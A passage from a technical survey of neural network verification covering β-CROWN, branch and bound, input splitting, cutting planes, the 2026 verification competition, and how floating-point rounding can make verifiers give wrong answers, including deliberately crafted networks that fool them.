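If the case requires zⱼ ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βzⱼ instead. Substitution then continues to the input as before. The last step still minimises over the whole box, but the extra term raises the bound at inputs outside the case, so they are less likely to determine the minimum.

In the case with neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 active, this gives

margin ≥ 1.2 − x1 + x2/2 + β(x1 + x2/2) = (β − 1)x1 + (0.5 + 0.5β)x2 + 1.2.

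| Multiplier β | Minimum over the square |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −1.3 |

At β = 1 the bound equals the exact minimum for the case. Every split neuron has its own multiplier, and the verifier optimises the multipliers together with the slopes. Wang and colleagues used 20 gradient steps for this, and proved that the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as a linear program with the split constraints if l and u stay fixed.

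Multipliers also let the verifier detect cases that contain no inputs. For instance, no input can satisfy both x + 0.5 ≤ 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0. Giving both constraints the same multiplier adds β(x + 0.5) − β(x − 0.5) = β to the bound, so the verifier can make the bound positive by raising β enough. This makes branch and bound with β-CROWN complete for ReLU networks, provided the optimisation converges once every neuron is split. In practice, the verifier nearly always finishes or runs out of time before splitting every neuron.

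Wang and colleagues ran 100 queries on each of the same three classifiers. The table gives the average time and, in brackets, the share of queries that timed out after an hour.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| Fast and Complete | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| β-CROWN, same splitting rule | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6 s (0%) |

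The times for the two older verifiers come from their own developers. Xu and colleagues ran Fast and Complete on an older GPU, so some of the improvement over it is due to hardware.

The limit on relaxing neurons one at a time still applies to each case, but a verifier that can process thousands of cases a second does not need the tightest relaxation for each. On an MNIST classifier trained on attacked images, with ε = 0.3, plain CROWN proved 1% of the test images robust. PRIMA, which relaxes several neurons together, proved 44.5%, averaging 136 seconds per image. A method based on semidefinite programming proved 43.4% and took over 20 hours per image. β-CROWN with branch and bound proved 70.5%, averaging 21 seconds per image, and attacks showed that no method could prove more than 76.5%.

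### Choosing which neuron to split

A poor choice of neuron can waste a split. If the verifier splits neuron 1 of the braking policy first and keeps the old values of l and u, the best bound stays at −0.05 in both cases. All the looseness comes from the upper line for neuron 2, so the verifier still has to split neuron 2 in each case and ends up with four cases instead of two.

BaBSR's splitting rule, which later verifiers adopted, gives each neuron a score that estimates how much the bound would rise if that neuron were split. One part of the score is the constant term that the neuron's relaxation contributes. In the braking policy, the upper line for neuron 2 lowers the bound by 0.75, while the lower line for neuron 1 has no constant term, so this part of the score favours splitting neuron 2.

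Filtered smart branching (FSB) computes bounds for splitting each of the few highest-scoring neurons, then splits the one that improves the bounds most. With β-CROWN on the Base network, it reduced the average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds. On the Deep network, it cut the number of cases from 205 to 41 but saved less than half a second because the queries were already easy.

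Other researchers trained a graph neural network to choose which neuron to split. In a verifier that solved a linear program for every case, this cut the average number of cases on the Deep network from 401 to 132. A bad choice can slow the verifier but cannot make it unsound, because the two cases together always cover every input.

### Splitting the input box

A verifier can also split the set of inputs. In the braking policy, it could cut the square in half at x1 = 0. For x1 between 0 and 1, both neuron inputs lie between −0.5 and 1.5 instead of −1.5 and 1.5. The upper line for neuron 2 becomes 0.75z2 + 0.375, and with slope 0.75 for neuron 1 the bound is

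margin ≥ 0.75x2 + 0.825 ≥ 0.075.

The other half has a bound of 0.575, so a single cut proves the property. Both neurons remain unstable in both halves, but their relaxations are tight enough.

Like Marabou's parallel runs, dividing the input box suits policies with few inputs better than image classifiers. Halving every coordinate once gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, but for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072, the number of boxes has more than 900 digits. Kaulen and colleagues report that the tool PyRAT likewise splits inputs on smaller networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

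Input splitting has other advantages for policies. Each half of a box is again a box, so the verifier needs no multipliers to keep track of the split. A smaller box also tightens the relaxation of every non-linear function in the computation, including any in the physics of the controlled system. α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU.

Li and colleagues describe two common rules for choosing which coordinate to cut. The first is to cut the longest side of the box. The second is to cut the coordinate i with the largest product of |Aᵢ| and the length of side i, where A·x + d is the linear lower bound that CROWN has just computed. They usually prefer the second rule but warn that it does not always help.

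The second rule does worse on the braking policy, for example. The policy's lower bound before any split is 0.5x2 + 0.45, which depends only on x2, so the rule cuts x2 instead of x1. The upper half then has a bound of 0.6, but the best bound on the lower half is exactly 0, which does not rule out a tie, so the verifier has to cut that half again to finish the proof.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that every behaviour of the network satisfies but that rules out some behaviours the relaxation wrongly allows. An example is h2 − h1 ≤ 1, which the braking policy satisfies throughout the square. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, the first bound propagation method that can use cuts of any form.

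A cut can enter the bound through a multiplier, just as a split does. For any γ ≥ 0,

margin ≥ h1 − h2 + 1.2 + γ(h2 − h1 − 1),

and γ = 1 gives the exact minimum of 0.2 without a split. GCP-CROWN takes its cuts from a mixed-integer programming solver, which generates them as part of its own search. The result is sound only if the cuts are valid.

A later method, BICCOS, derives cuts from cases that the verifier has already proved. If the verifier has proved the case where neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, no counterexample can have that combination. This gives the cut a1 ≤ a5, where a1 and a5 are integer variables that record whether each neuron is active. The verifier can use this cut in the rest of the search. The method resembles clause learning in NeuralSAT, except that a cut can also tighten a relaxation before the verifier has split either neuron.

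*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of both kinds of cut. On a set of 30 difficult CIFAR-10 queries called oval22, β-CROWN proved 20 without cuts and 25 with either kind. The average time per proved query rose from 29 seconds without cuts to 32 with BICCOS and 64 with the solver's cuts. The gains were smaller on larger networks. On 200 queries for CIFAR-100 classifiers, which sort images into 100 classes, BICCOS raised the number of proofs from 119 to 121.

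### Activations other than ReLU

Splitting a ReLU at zero makes it linear in both cases, but tanh and sigmoid are curved everywhere. GenBaB, another component of α,β-CROWN, extends neuron splitting to such functions. It chooses a point s, creates one case with z ≤ s and another with z ≥ s, and bounds the function in each case with new upper and lower lines.

For tanh between −1.5 and 1.5, the upper line lies up to about 0.25 above the curve. Splitting at zero lets the verifier keep this error below 0.19 in both halves. Further splits reduce the error but never remove it, and Wang and colleagues note that this makes completeness hard to guarantee for these activations.

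### Clipping away the proved inputs

Branch and bound would work better if the verifier recomputed l and u for every hidden neuron in every case, but Wang and colleagues found this too slow. Their verifier computes these bounds once at the start and then updates only those of the neurons it splits. Clip-and-Verify, which the developers of α,β-CROWN added to it in 2025, tightens the other neurons' bounds with less computation than recomputing them.

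One version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. The first bound on the braking policy's margin, 0.5x2 + 0.45, is positive wherever x2 is above −0.9, so the verifier only has to check the strip of the square with x2 between −1 and −0.9. Bounding the margin again over this strip gives a lower bound of 0.066, which completes the proof without a split.

In general, the unproved inputs satisfy a linear constraint a·x + c ≤ 0. If aᵢ is positive, the verifier can lower the upper limit on xᵢ to

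xᵢ ≤ −(c + the smallest possible sum of the other terms aⱼxⱼ)/aᵢ.

If aᵢ is negative, the same formula gives a new lower limit. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds for the hidden neurons over the smaller box. In an example with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for computing the bounds from scratch.

Neuron splits provide such constraints too. If the verifier splits neuron 1 of the braking policy, the inactive case requires x1 ≤ −x2/2, so x1 cannot exceed 0.5. This lowers the upper bound on z2 from 1.5 to 1 and raises the lower bound on the margin from −0.05 to 0.2. Clipping therefore lets the verifier prove one of the two cases that the poor choice of neuron had left open.

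The other version, complete clipping, applies the constraints directly when it bounds each hidden neuron, using one multiplier per constraint. With a single constraint, the best multiplier is either zero or a value that makes some input's coefficient zero, so the verifier can find it by sorting these values. With several constraints, the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds to reach similar accuracy, even when limited to ten iterations.

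The table shows results on three benchmarks that verifiers usually solve by splitting inputs. The second benchmark consists of stability conditions for neural network controllers, and the third consists of networks used in computer systems.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million boxes, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
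| Controller stability | 142 million boxes, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Computer systems | 4.4 million boxes, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of boxes by up to 96%, but the extra work per box sometimes outweighed the saving. On harder problems, it allowed the verifier to finish instead of timing out. For one stability condition on a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days without clipping, but it finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping.

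When the verifier splits neurons, clipping mostly increases the number of proofs. Adding it to BICCOS raised the number from 25 to 27 on oval22 and from 121 to 131 on the CIFAR-100 queries. On a set of vision transformers, clipping with β-CROWN raised the share of proved queries from 59% to 61% and halved the average time.

### The steps of an α,β-CROWN run

α,β-CROWN takes its name from the optimised slopes α and multipliers β. Ladner and colleagues list GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and GenBaB among the components of the 2026 version. The order of the steps is configurable, but Li and colleagues describe a typical run on a control problem as follows:

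1. **Attack.** PGD searches for a counterexample from a large batch of starting points. If it finds one, the run ends and the property is false.
2. **Quick bound.** The verifier bounds the margin over the whole input set without splitting. If the bound is positive, the run ends with a proof. Otherwise, the verifier keeps the bounds on the hidden neurons for the next step.
3. **Branch and bound.** The verifier splits the problem and bounds the resulting cases in batches. It also continues to search for counterexamples, which may be easier to find in a smaller box.
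4. **Time-out.** If neither a proof nor a counterexample has turned up within the time limit, the answer is "unknown".

On the braking policy, the attack finds nothing because no counterexample exists. The quick bound is −0.05, and branch and bound then completes the proof. If the constant were 0.9 instead of 1.2, the attack could find the counterexample (1, −1) in the first step and end the run.

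When a run times out, the lowest bound among the remaining cases is still a valid lower bound on the margin over the whole set, and it is often higher than the quick bound.

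## Which networks the tools can handle

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved queries about a network with 138 million parameters in seconds but timed out on networks with about 70,000. The outcome of a run depends mainly on how many neurons are unstable, how many inputs can vary, how large ε is and how the network was trained. The verifier must also be able to bound every operation in the network, which rules out some architectures.

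### Why size is a poor guide

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, most of them in under 30 seconds. The competition also had 200 queries about two small vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of these within the 100-second limit for each.

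| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 1 pixel up to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

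The VGG16 queries were less demanding than the transformer queries. Some allow only a single pixel to change, although the three slowest took α,β-CROWN over 1,000 seconds each. In the transformer queries, every input value can move by 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the transformer benchmark, had also removed the images whose robustness a simple CROWN-like bound could prove.

More parameters make each bound slower to compute, but they add cases to the search only if more neurons become unstable. This happens as ε grows. Suppose the braking policy observes the state (1, 0) instead of (0, 0). Both neurons then receive an input of 1, which can change by at most 1.5ε. As long as ε is below 2/3, both neurons stay active, the margin equals x2 + 1.2, and one pass of bound propagation finds its true minimum. Above 2/3, both neurons are unstable.

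A program called ReluSplitter shows the effect of unstable neurons on their own. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with fewer stable neurons. Such rewriting is always possible. For instance, if a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron outputs z, which equals

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2.

Two unstable neurons can therefore replace one stable neuron. Ladner and colleagues included 120 queries from a benchmark built with this program. α,β-CROWN solved all of them, while PyRAT solved 94.

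When few inputs can vary, a verifier can split the input box instead of the neurons. The lattice networks have only two inputs. The largest have tens of millions of parameters, many of them zero, but α,β-CROWN took less than 8 seconds on each.

The taxiing controller steers an aircraft using camera images, so it would normally have one input per pixel. The benchmark's designers connected it to a network that generates such images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two that represent changes in the surroundings. Eight verifiers solved all 60 queries, but these proofs cover only images the generator can produce, and a real camera may record others.

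### Networks trained for verification

Certified training adjusts a network's weights so that a verifier can prove more about it. MTL-IBP, a recent method, penalises errors on attacked images as well as worst-case errors computed with interval bounds. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six convolutional networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

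| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy without distortion | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

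In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. Those queries alone took almost 35 days of computing time.

The timeouts make it hard to tell which network is more robust. At ε = 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a lower proved robustness than the standard one, 60.28% against 66.04%. But if all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would be ahead, with 74.6% against 72.6%.

The networks trained for ε = 8/255 had far fewer timeouts than those trained for 2/255, even though the perturbation sets were larger. This is likely because training for a larger ε favours tight bounds more strongly. It also lowers accuracy, which is below 58% for both networks.

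Kaulen turned these results into a competition benchmark of 60 queries. For each network, he drew two queries that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out. The competition's time limits averaged six minutes per query. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

### Operations that verifiers can bound

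Exact encodings cover only piecewise linear operations such as ReLU and max-pooling, so smooth functions such as tanh need a relaxation. Many verifiers support only a few operations. Of the eight complete verifiers König tested, all supported ReLU, but only four supported max-pooling, four sigmoid and three tanh. A verifier that supports an operation may still solve few queries that involve it. Marabou, the only one of the five CPU-based verifiers that could process networks with max-pooling, solved 5 of 400 such queries on MNIST and none of 100 on CIFAR-10.

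In 2026, verifiers still differ in the types of network they can handle. Bright, a new branch-and-bound verifier, accepts only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT also accept recurrent networks and transformers.

Binarised networks, whose weights or activations are −1 or 1, are hard for a different reason. Their activation function jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. If a neuron's input can fall on either side of zero, the lines bounding its output from above and below must be at least 2 apart at zero, however small the input range is. In a benchmark of 45 queries about binarised traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, but no tool proved any property.

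### Attention

Transformers use an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of the input. The network computes three vectors for each part i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then compares every query with every key:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the vectors.

A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1:

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))

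The output for part i is the weighted sum wᵢ₁v₁ + … + wᵢₙvₙ. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, first to compute the scores and again to compute the weighted sum.

Linear bounds on products can be loose. Suppose p and q both lie between −1 and 1 and are always equal. Their product is a square, so it is never negative. But the linear lower bound that α,β-CROWN uses for products becomes −2p − 1 here, which can be as low as −3. The corresponding bound from the upper ends of the two ranges is 2p − 1, and the best mixture of the two only shows that the product is at least −1.

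Softmax adds another source of error. With two scores between −1 and 1, each weight can range from about 0.12 to 0.88. A verifier that bounds the weights separately allows both to be 0.88 at once, although they must sum to 1.

Li and colleagues note that a verifier can process a transformer like any other computation graph. However, approximation errors add up across heads and layers, and splitting a neuron does not make attention linear.

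### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy keeps a hidden state that it updates with each observation, so its action depends on earlier observations as well as the current one. Verifying a decision therefore requires either specifying the possible hidden states or including the earlier steps in the query.

The second approach, unrolling, makes one copy of the network for each time step and feeds each copy's hidden state into the next copy. The result is an ordinary feed-forward network, but it grows with the length of the history. Unrolling a 300-neuron policy over fifty steps gives a network of 15,000 neurons, and the observations at all fifty steps can vary.

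Errors can also build up in the memory. Take a policy with a single memory value that it updates by

cₜ = ReLU(cₜ₋₁/2 + xₜ).

If every observation can be off by ε, the memory can eventually be off by almost 2ε, because the errors add up as ε + ε/2 + ε/4 and so on. Without the division by 2, the error could grow by ε at every step. A perturbation set that covers only the latest observation leaves out the error accumulated from earlier ones.

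Marzari and colleagues give a table of the architectures that each policy verification method accepts. Most of the methods accept only fully connected or convolutional networks. Recurrent networks appear in two rows of the table and transformers in one.

### Operations that change the shape of the output

Some operations return a different number of values for different inputs. An object detector, for example, may keep only the detections above a certain confidence. A bound propagation verifier needs a fixed list of values to bound, so it cannot directly process an output whose length varies. Agate, another new verifier in the competition, did not support such operations.

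Benchmark designers often work around these limits by changing the network. For an object detection benchmark based on YOLO, the α,β-CROWN team replaced most of the network with a much smaller one and stated the property in terms of its raw outputs. For a database index in which one network chooses which of several others to run, the designers trained a single larger network instead, because verifiers could not easily handle the choice. In such cases the proof applies only to the modified network, so someone who deploys the original cannot rely on it.

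### How far proofs reach for large policies

Vision-language-action policies take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They usually contain a large pretrained transformer, and many have billions of parameters. None of the networks described in the 2026 competition is a vision-language-action policy.

The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers with three attention heads each. They classify 32-by-32-pixel images with about 60% accuracy, and use batch normalisation instead of the layer normalisation usual in transformers. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries unsolved.

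The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, in about a second each. This result needs confirmation because the designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark would rarely expose a tool that wrongly reports a proof.

Verifiers can handle larger networks with transformer components if few inputs can vary. One benchmark consists of image generators with only five inputs and 500,000 to 68 million parameters. Some of the generators include a vision transformer. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the benchmark's 21 queries.

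A third option is to verify only a small part of the system. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the classifier that takes those numbers as input. This classifier has 128 hidden neurons and detects, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings, converted them to numbers and drew the smallest box around the results. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 queries about these boxes. A proof covers every point in the box, but a rewording that the designers did not generate may fall outside it.

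### ONNX and VNN-LIB

Most verifiers read the network and the property from two separate files. The network is usually in ONNX, a common format for trained models that stores a network as a graph of operations. The property is in VNN-LIB, a text format that describes what a counterexample would look like. In version 1.0, the query for the braking policy could be written like this, with Y0 as the score of "brake" and Y1 as the score of "continue":

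```
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes four problems with the earlier version of the format. It has no formal grammar, so tools accept slightly different variants. It allows only one network with one input and one output. It does not specify whether numbers are exact or rounded, or define precisely what a query means.

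Users had to work around the second problem by changing their networks. The old format could not express output bounds that depend on the input, as the taxiing controller's do, so the designers added a connection that copies the input to the output. To ask questions about two networks, users merged them into one ONNX file. The merged file differed from the networks in use, and the verifier could not share bounds between copies.

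Version 2.0 allows several networks, several inputs and outputs, and conditions on hidden layers. Users also declare the type of number. A query can state that two networks are equal, which makes it possible to compare a policy's decisions at two different observations. For example, this query asks whether raising x2 can ever make the braking policy stop braking:

```
(declare-network first
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
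  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
(declare-network second (equal-to first)
  (declare-input V float32 [2])
  (declare-output W float32 [2]))
(assert (and (== X[0] V[0]) (<= X[1] V[1])))
(assert (and (> Y[0] Y[1]) (<= W[0] W[1])))
```

A counterexample would be two observations with the same x1 where the policy brakes at the lower x2 but not at the higher one. None exists, because raising x2 can only raise h1 and lower h2.

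VNN-LIB 2.0 still depends on ONNX, which has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group has been writing one for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues therefore list what VNN-LIB needs from a network format and define the language in terms of that list. When ONNX changes, only the link between ONNX and VNN-LIB needs updating. They also used the proof assistant Agda to check that the whole definition is consistent.

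All 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track were available in both versions, and four others used only version 2.0. One of those four tests whether the ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its properties. The language supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so any sines or cosines in a property still have to be built into the network.

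### The 2026 competition

The organisers run every tool themselves, on cloud computers of equal cost. Each team chooses from three types of machine, and ten of the thirteen tools ran on a machine with a recent GPU. Every query has a time limit, but faster answers earn no extra points.

Participants vote on the benchmarks. Those supported by at least half of the participants form the regular track, and the others form the extended track. On each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool gets 100, which gives every benchmark equal weight. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 queries in total, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

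| Place | Tool | Score | Queries solved | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | – |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 3 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 2 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 5 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 4 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | – |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | – |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | – |
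| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | – |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 6 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 7 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | – |

The 2025 places come from Kaulen and colleagues, who ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks. NeuralSAT would have come third in 2026 without its penalties for wrong answers. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT also took the first three places in the extended track, scoring 600, 574 and 478 points out of 600.

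The second-placed tool, vibecheck, did not exist a year earlier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The tool combines known techniques, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new. It received no penalties and had or shared the best score on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The same team's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh. The result shows how quickly experts can now build a competitive tool, but Bak had years of experience with verifiers, so a newcomer may not be able to do the same.

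SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that shows how many queries need no advanced methods. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a query into subproblems. It solved 46% of the regular queries, including 149 of 150 in a malware classification benchmark. Most of its answers were counterexamples, and it proved only 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982, so most of α,β-CROWN's proofs needed more than a single round of bounding.

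The hardest benchmarks for α,β-CROWN were the vision transformers, where it solved 62% of the queries, and the networks from certified training, where it solved 63%. It solved 80% of the queries about CIFAR-100 classifiers and 80% of those about traffic signs. ACAS Xu is no longer difficult, since three tools solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds each.

### No verifier is best on every network

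The ranking may overstate how well the top tools would do on a new network. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, point out that developers see the benchmarks in advance and can adapt their tools to them. Someone with a new policy usually runs a verifier with its default settings. NNV's developers say they choose a method for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's say their tool needs no tuning. Ladner and colleagues aim for less tuning in future competitions.

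Developers can also propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the regular track, which could favour its own tool. But α,β-CROWN had the best score, alone or tied, on 21 benchmarks, and its own team had proposed the other three.

König and colleagues ran eight verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers from earlier research, using about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. No verifier was best in every case, and the leading ones often solved different queries. For each group, the table shows how many queries at least one verifier solved at ε = 0.012.

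| Networks | Queries | Solved by CPU verifiers | Solved by GPU verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 2,500 | 1,913 | 2,308 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 2,500 | 972 | 2,364 |
| MNIST, tanh | 600 | 556 | 319 |
| CIFAR-10, tanh | 600 | 0 | 497 |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 600 | 581 | 307 |
| CIFAR-10, sigmoid | 600 | 0 | 547 |

VeriNet is the only CPU verifier in the study that accepts tanh activations. It solved far more of the MNIST tanh queries than α,β-CROWN and another GPU verifier together. On CIFAR-10 it solved none, while the GPU verifiers solved 497, nearly all by finding counterexamples.

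The tools have changed since that study, and the leaders of the 2026 competition differ less. On TinyImageNet, for example, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each proved 139 properties, and they found 38 and 39 counterexamples respectively. When verifiers solve different queries, König and colleagues suggest running several in parallel. This takes more computing power, but the user does not have to know in advance which verifier suits the network.

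## When a verifier's answer can be wrong

Two verifiers sometimes give opposite answers to the same query, even though the method behind each is sound in theory. A proof of soundness assumes exact arithmetic and a program that follows the algorithm. In practice, the network that runs on a car or an aircraft rounds its results, so it is not quite the function that the verifier analysed. The verifier also rounds, and may report a bound that is slightly too high. Its code may also contain bugs.

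### How rounding changes a network

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, with an exponent and a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps about seven decimal digits and double precision about sixteen. Each operation rounds its result to a number that the format can hold, so the order of operations can change the answer. In an extreme example from *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021), working from left to right in double precision gives 0 for 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ but 2020 for 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020.

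Suppose the constant in the braking policy were 1.00000001 instead of 1.2. The exact minimum margin over the square would be 10⁻⁸, so a verifier would be right to report the property as proved. But single precision rounds this constant to 1. A program that runs the policy in single precision gets 1.5 for both scores at (1, −1), and this tie violates the property even though the proof is correct for the mathematical function.

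The size of the error also depends on the software. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five PyTorch implementations of a convolutional layer, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. With the same weights and image, the five usually give slightly different outputs.

The pair then looked for wrong answers from MIPVerify, the integer-programming verifier, on two image classifiers trained on attacked images. They darkened each test image until the smallest margin MIPVerify calculated was barely above zero. Then they searched for an allowed distortion that changed the label the running network gave. They tested 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 on all five implementations and found such a distortion in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast but less accurate GPU method, accounted for 32 of the 82.

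Jia and Rinard chose images where the smallest error would matter, so this does not mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are wrong in general. CROWN avoided these mistakes because it is less precise. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened versions. When loose bounds are enough to prove robustness, the true margin is often well above the rounding error. However, CROWN did report a false proof for a network that Jia and Rinard built to cause one, and they found counterexamples to that proof on all five implementations.

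### Networks designed to mislead a verifier

Rounding errors are normally tiny, but a network can be designed to make their effect as large as its designer likes. Zombori and colleagues built a small network whose output depends on a small number that may be lost to rounding, depending on the order in which a program adds it to two very large ones. About half of the input range belonged to each class, but MIPVerify reported that the class never changed, for every version they tried and with three different solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK).

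They then hid this mechanism in a digit classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had measured a worst-case error of 4.38% at ε = 0.1. In the modified network, slightly brightening one corner pixel changes the answer to the next digit, such as from 3 to 4, so the true worst-case error is 100%. MIPVerify still reported 4.38%. Such a failure is unlikely to happen by accident, but it matters if a regulator or customer uses a verifier to approve a network from an untrusted supplier.

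Zombori and colleagues also ran less thorough tests on other verifiers. Neurify wrongly reported the modified classifier as safe on all 1,000 images, though a fault in its code may have contributed. The tool nnenum made the same error on 180 of 980 images, and RefinePoly, which combines DeepPoly with integer programming, on 33. An ordinary PGD attack exposed the hidden behaviour on more than 30% of images, so it caught cases a complete verifier had missed. With a more complicated trigger, the attack missed the behaviour too.

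As a defence, the team suggests randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion before verification. This stops the large numbers from cancelling, and it left the original classifier's accuracy and verified error unchanged. The hidden mechanism stopped working in about half of the trials, and when it still worked, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of images. The user should then deploy the altered network, because the original may still contain the mechanism. The team expects other designs could get around this defence.

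### Rounding in the safe direction

A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors by using directed rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With three digits, for example, it would store 2/3 as the interval from 0.666 to 0.667. If every later step does the same, the exact result lies inside the computed interval.

On CPUs, PyRAT uses directed rounding, but switching between rounding modes slows it down. Its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which does not let programs choose the rounding direction, so it loses the guarantee that directed rounding provides. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, ran both versions on nine queries with known answers, allowing five minutes for each. The CPU version answered only one query, and its answer was correct. The GPU version answered three and got two wrong.

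Interval constraint solvers, such as IBEX, also use directed rounding. They keep an interval for every variable and narrow it with each constraint, much as Reluplex tightens its bounds. If narrowing does not settle the question, the solver cuts a box of intervals in half and repeats. Tsao and Talbot built such a solver, JET, that runs on a GPU with directed rounding. It gave no wrong answers on the nine queries, but it found only two counterexamples and proved nothing. Plain intervals are loose, and JET also breaks each layer into a very large number of small constraints.

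Even if a verifier rounds safely, its bounds must also allow for every rounding error the deployed network can make if the guarantee is to cover that network. These errors depend on how the network runs, so a guarantee for one convolution method may not hold for Winograd convolution or for hardware with lower precision. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers to state which implementations their results cover. Alternatively, developers can restrict the network's values to coarse steps, so that a program can round away any error after each layer. Every implementation then gives the same result, but this requires training the network with the restriction.

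### Proofs that another program can check

When Marabou reports that a property holds, it can write out a proof that lists the cases it checked and, for each case, gives a sum of constraints that is a contradiction. For the braking policy, two cases are enough. A counterexample would need h2 − h1 ≥ 1.2.

- If neuron 2 is inactive, h2 = 0. Adding h1 ≥ 0 to the condition above gives h2 ≥ 1.2, and therefore 0 ≥ 1.2.
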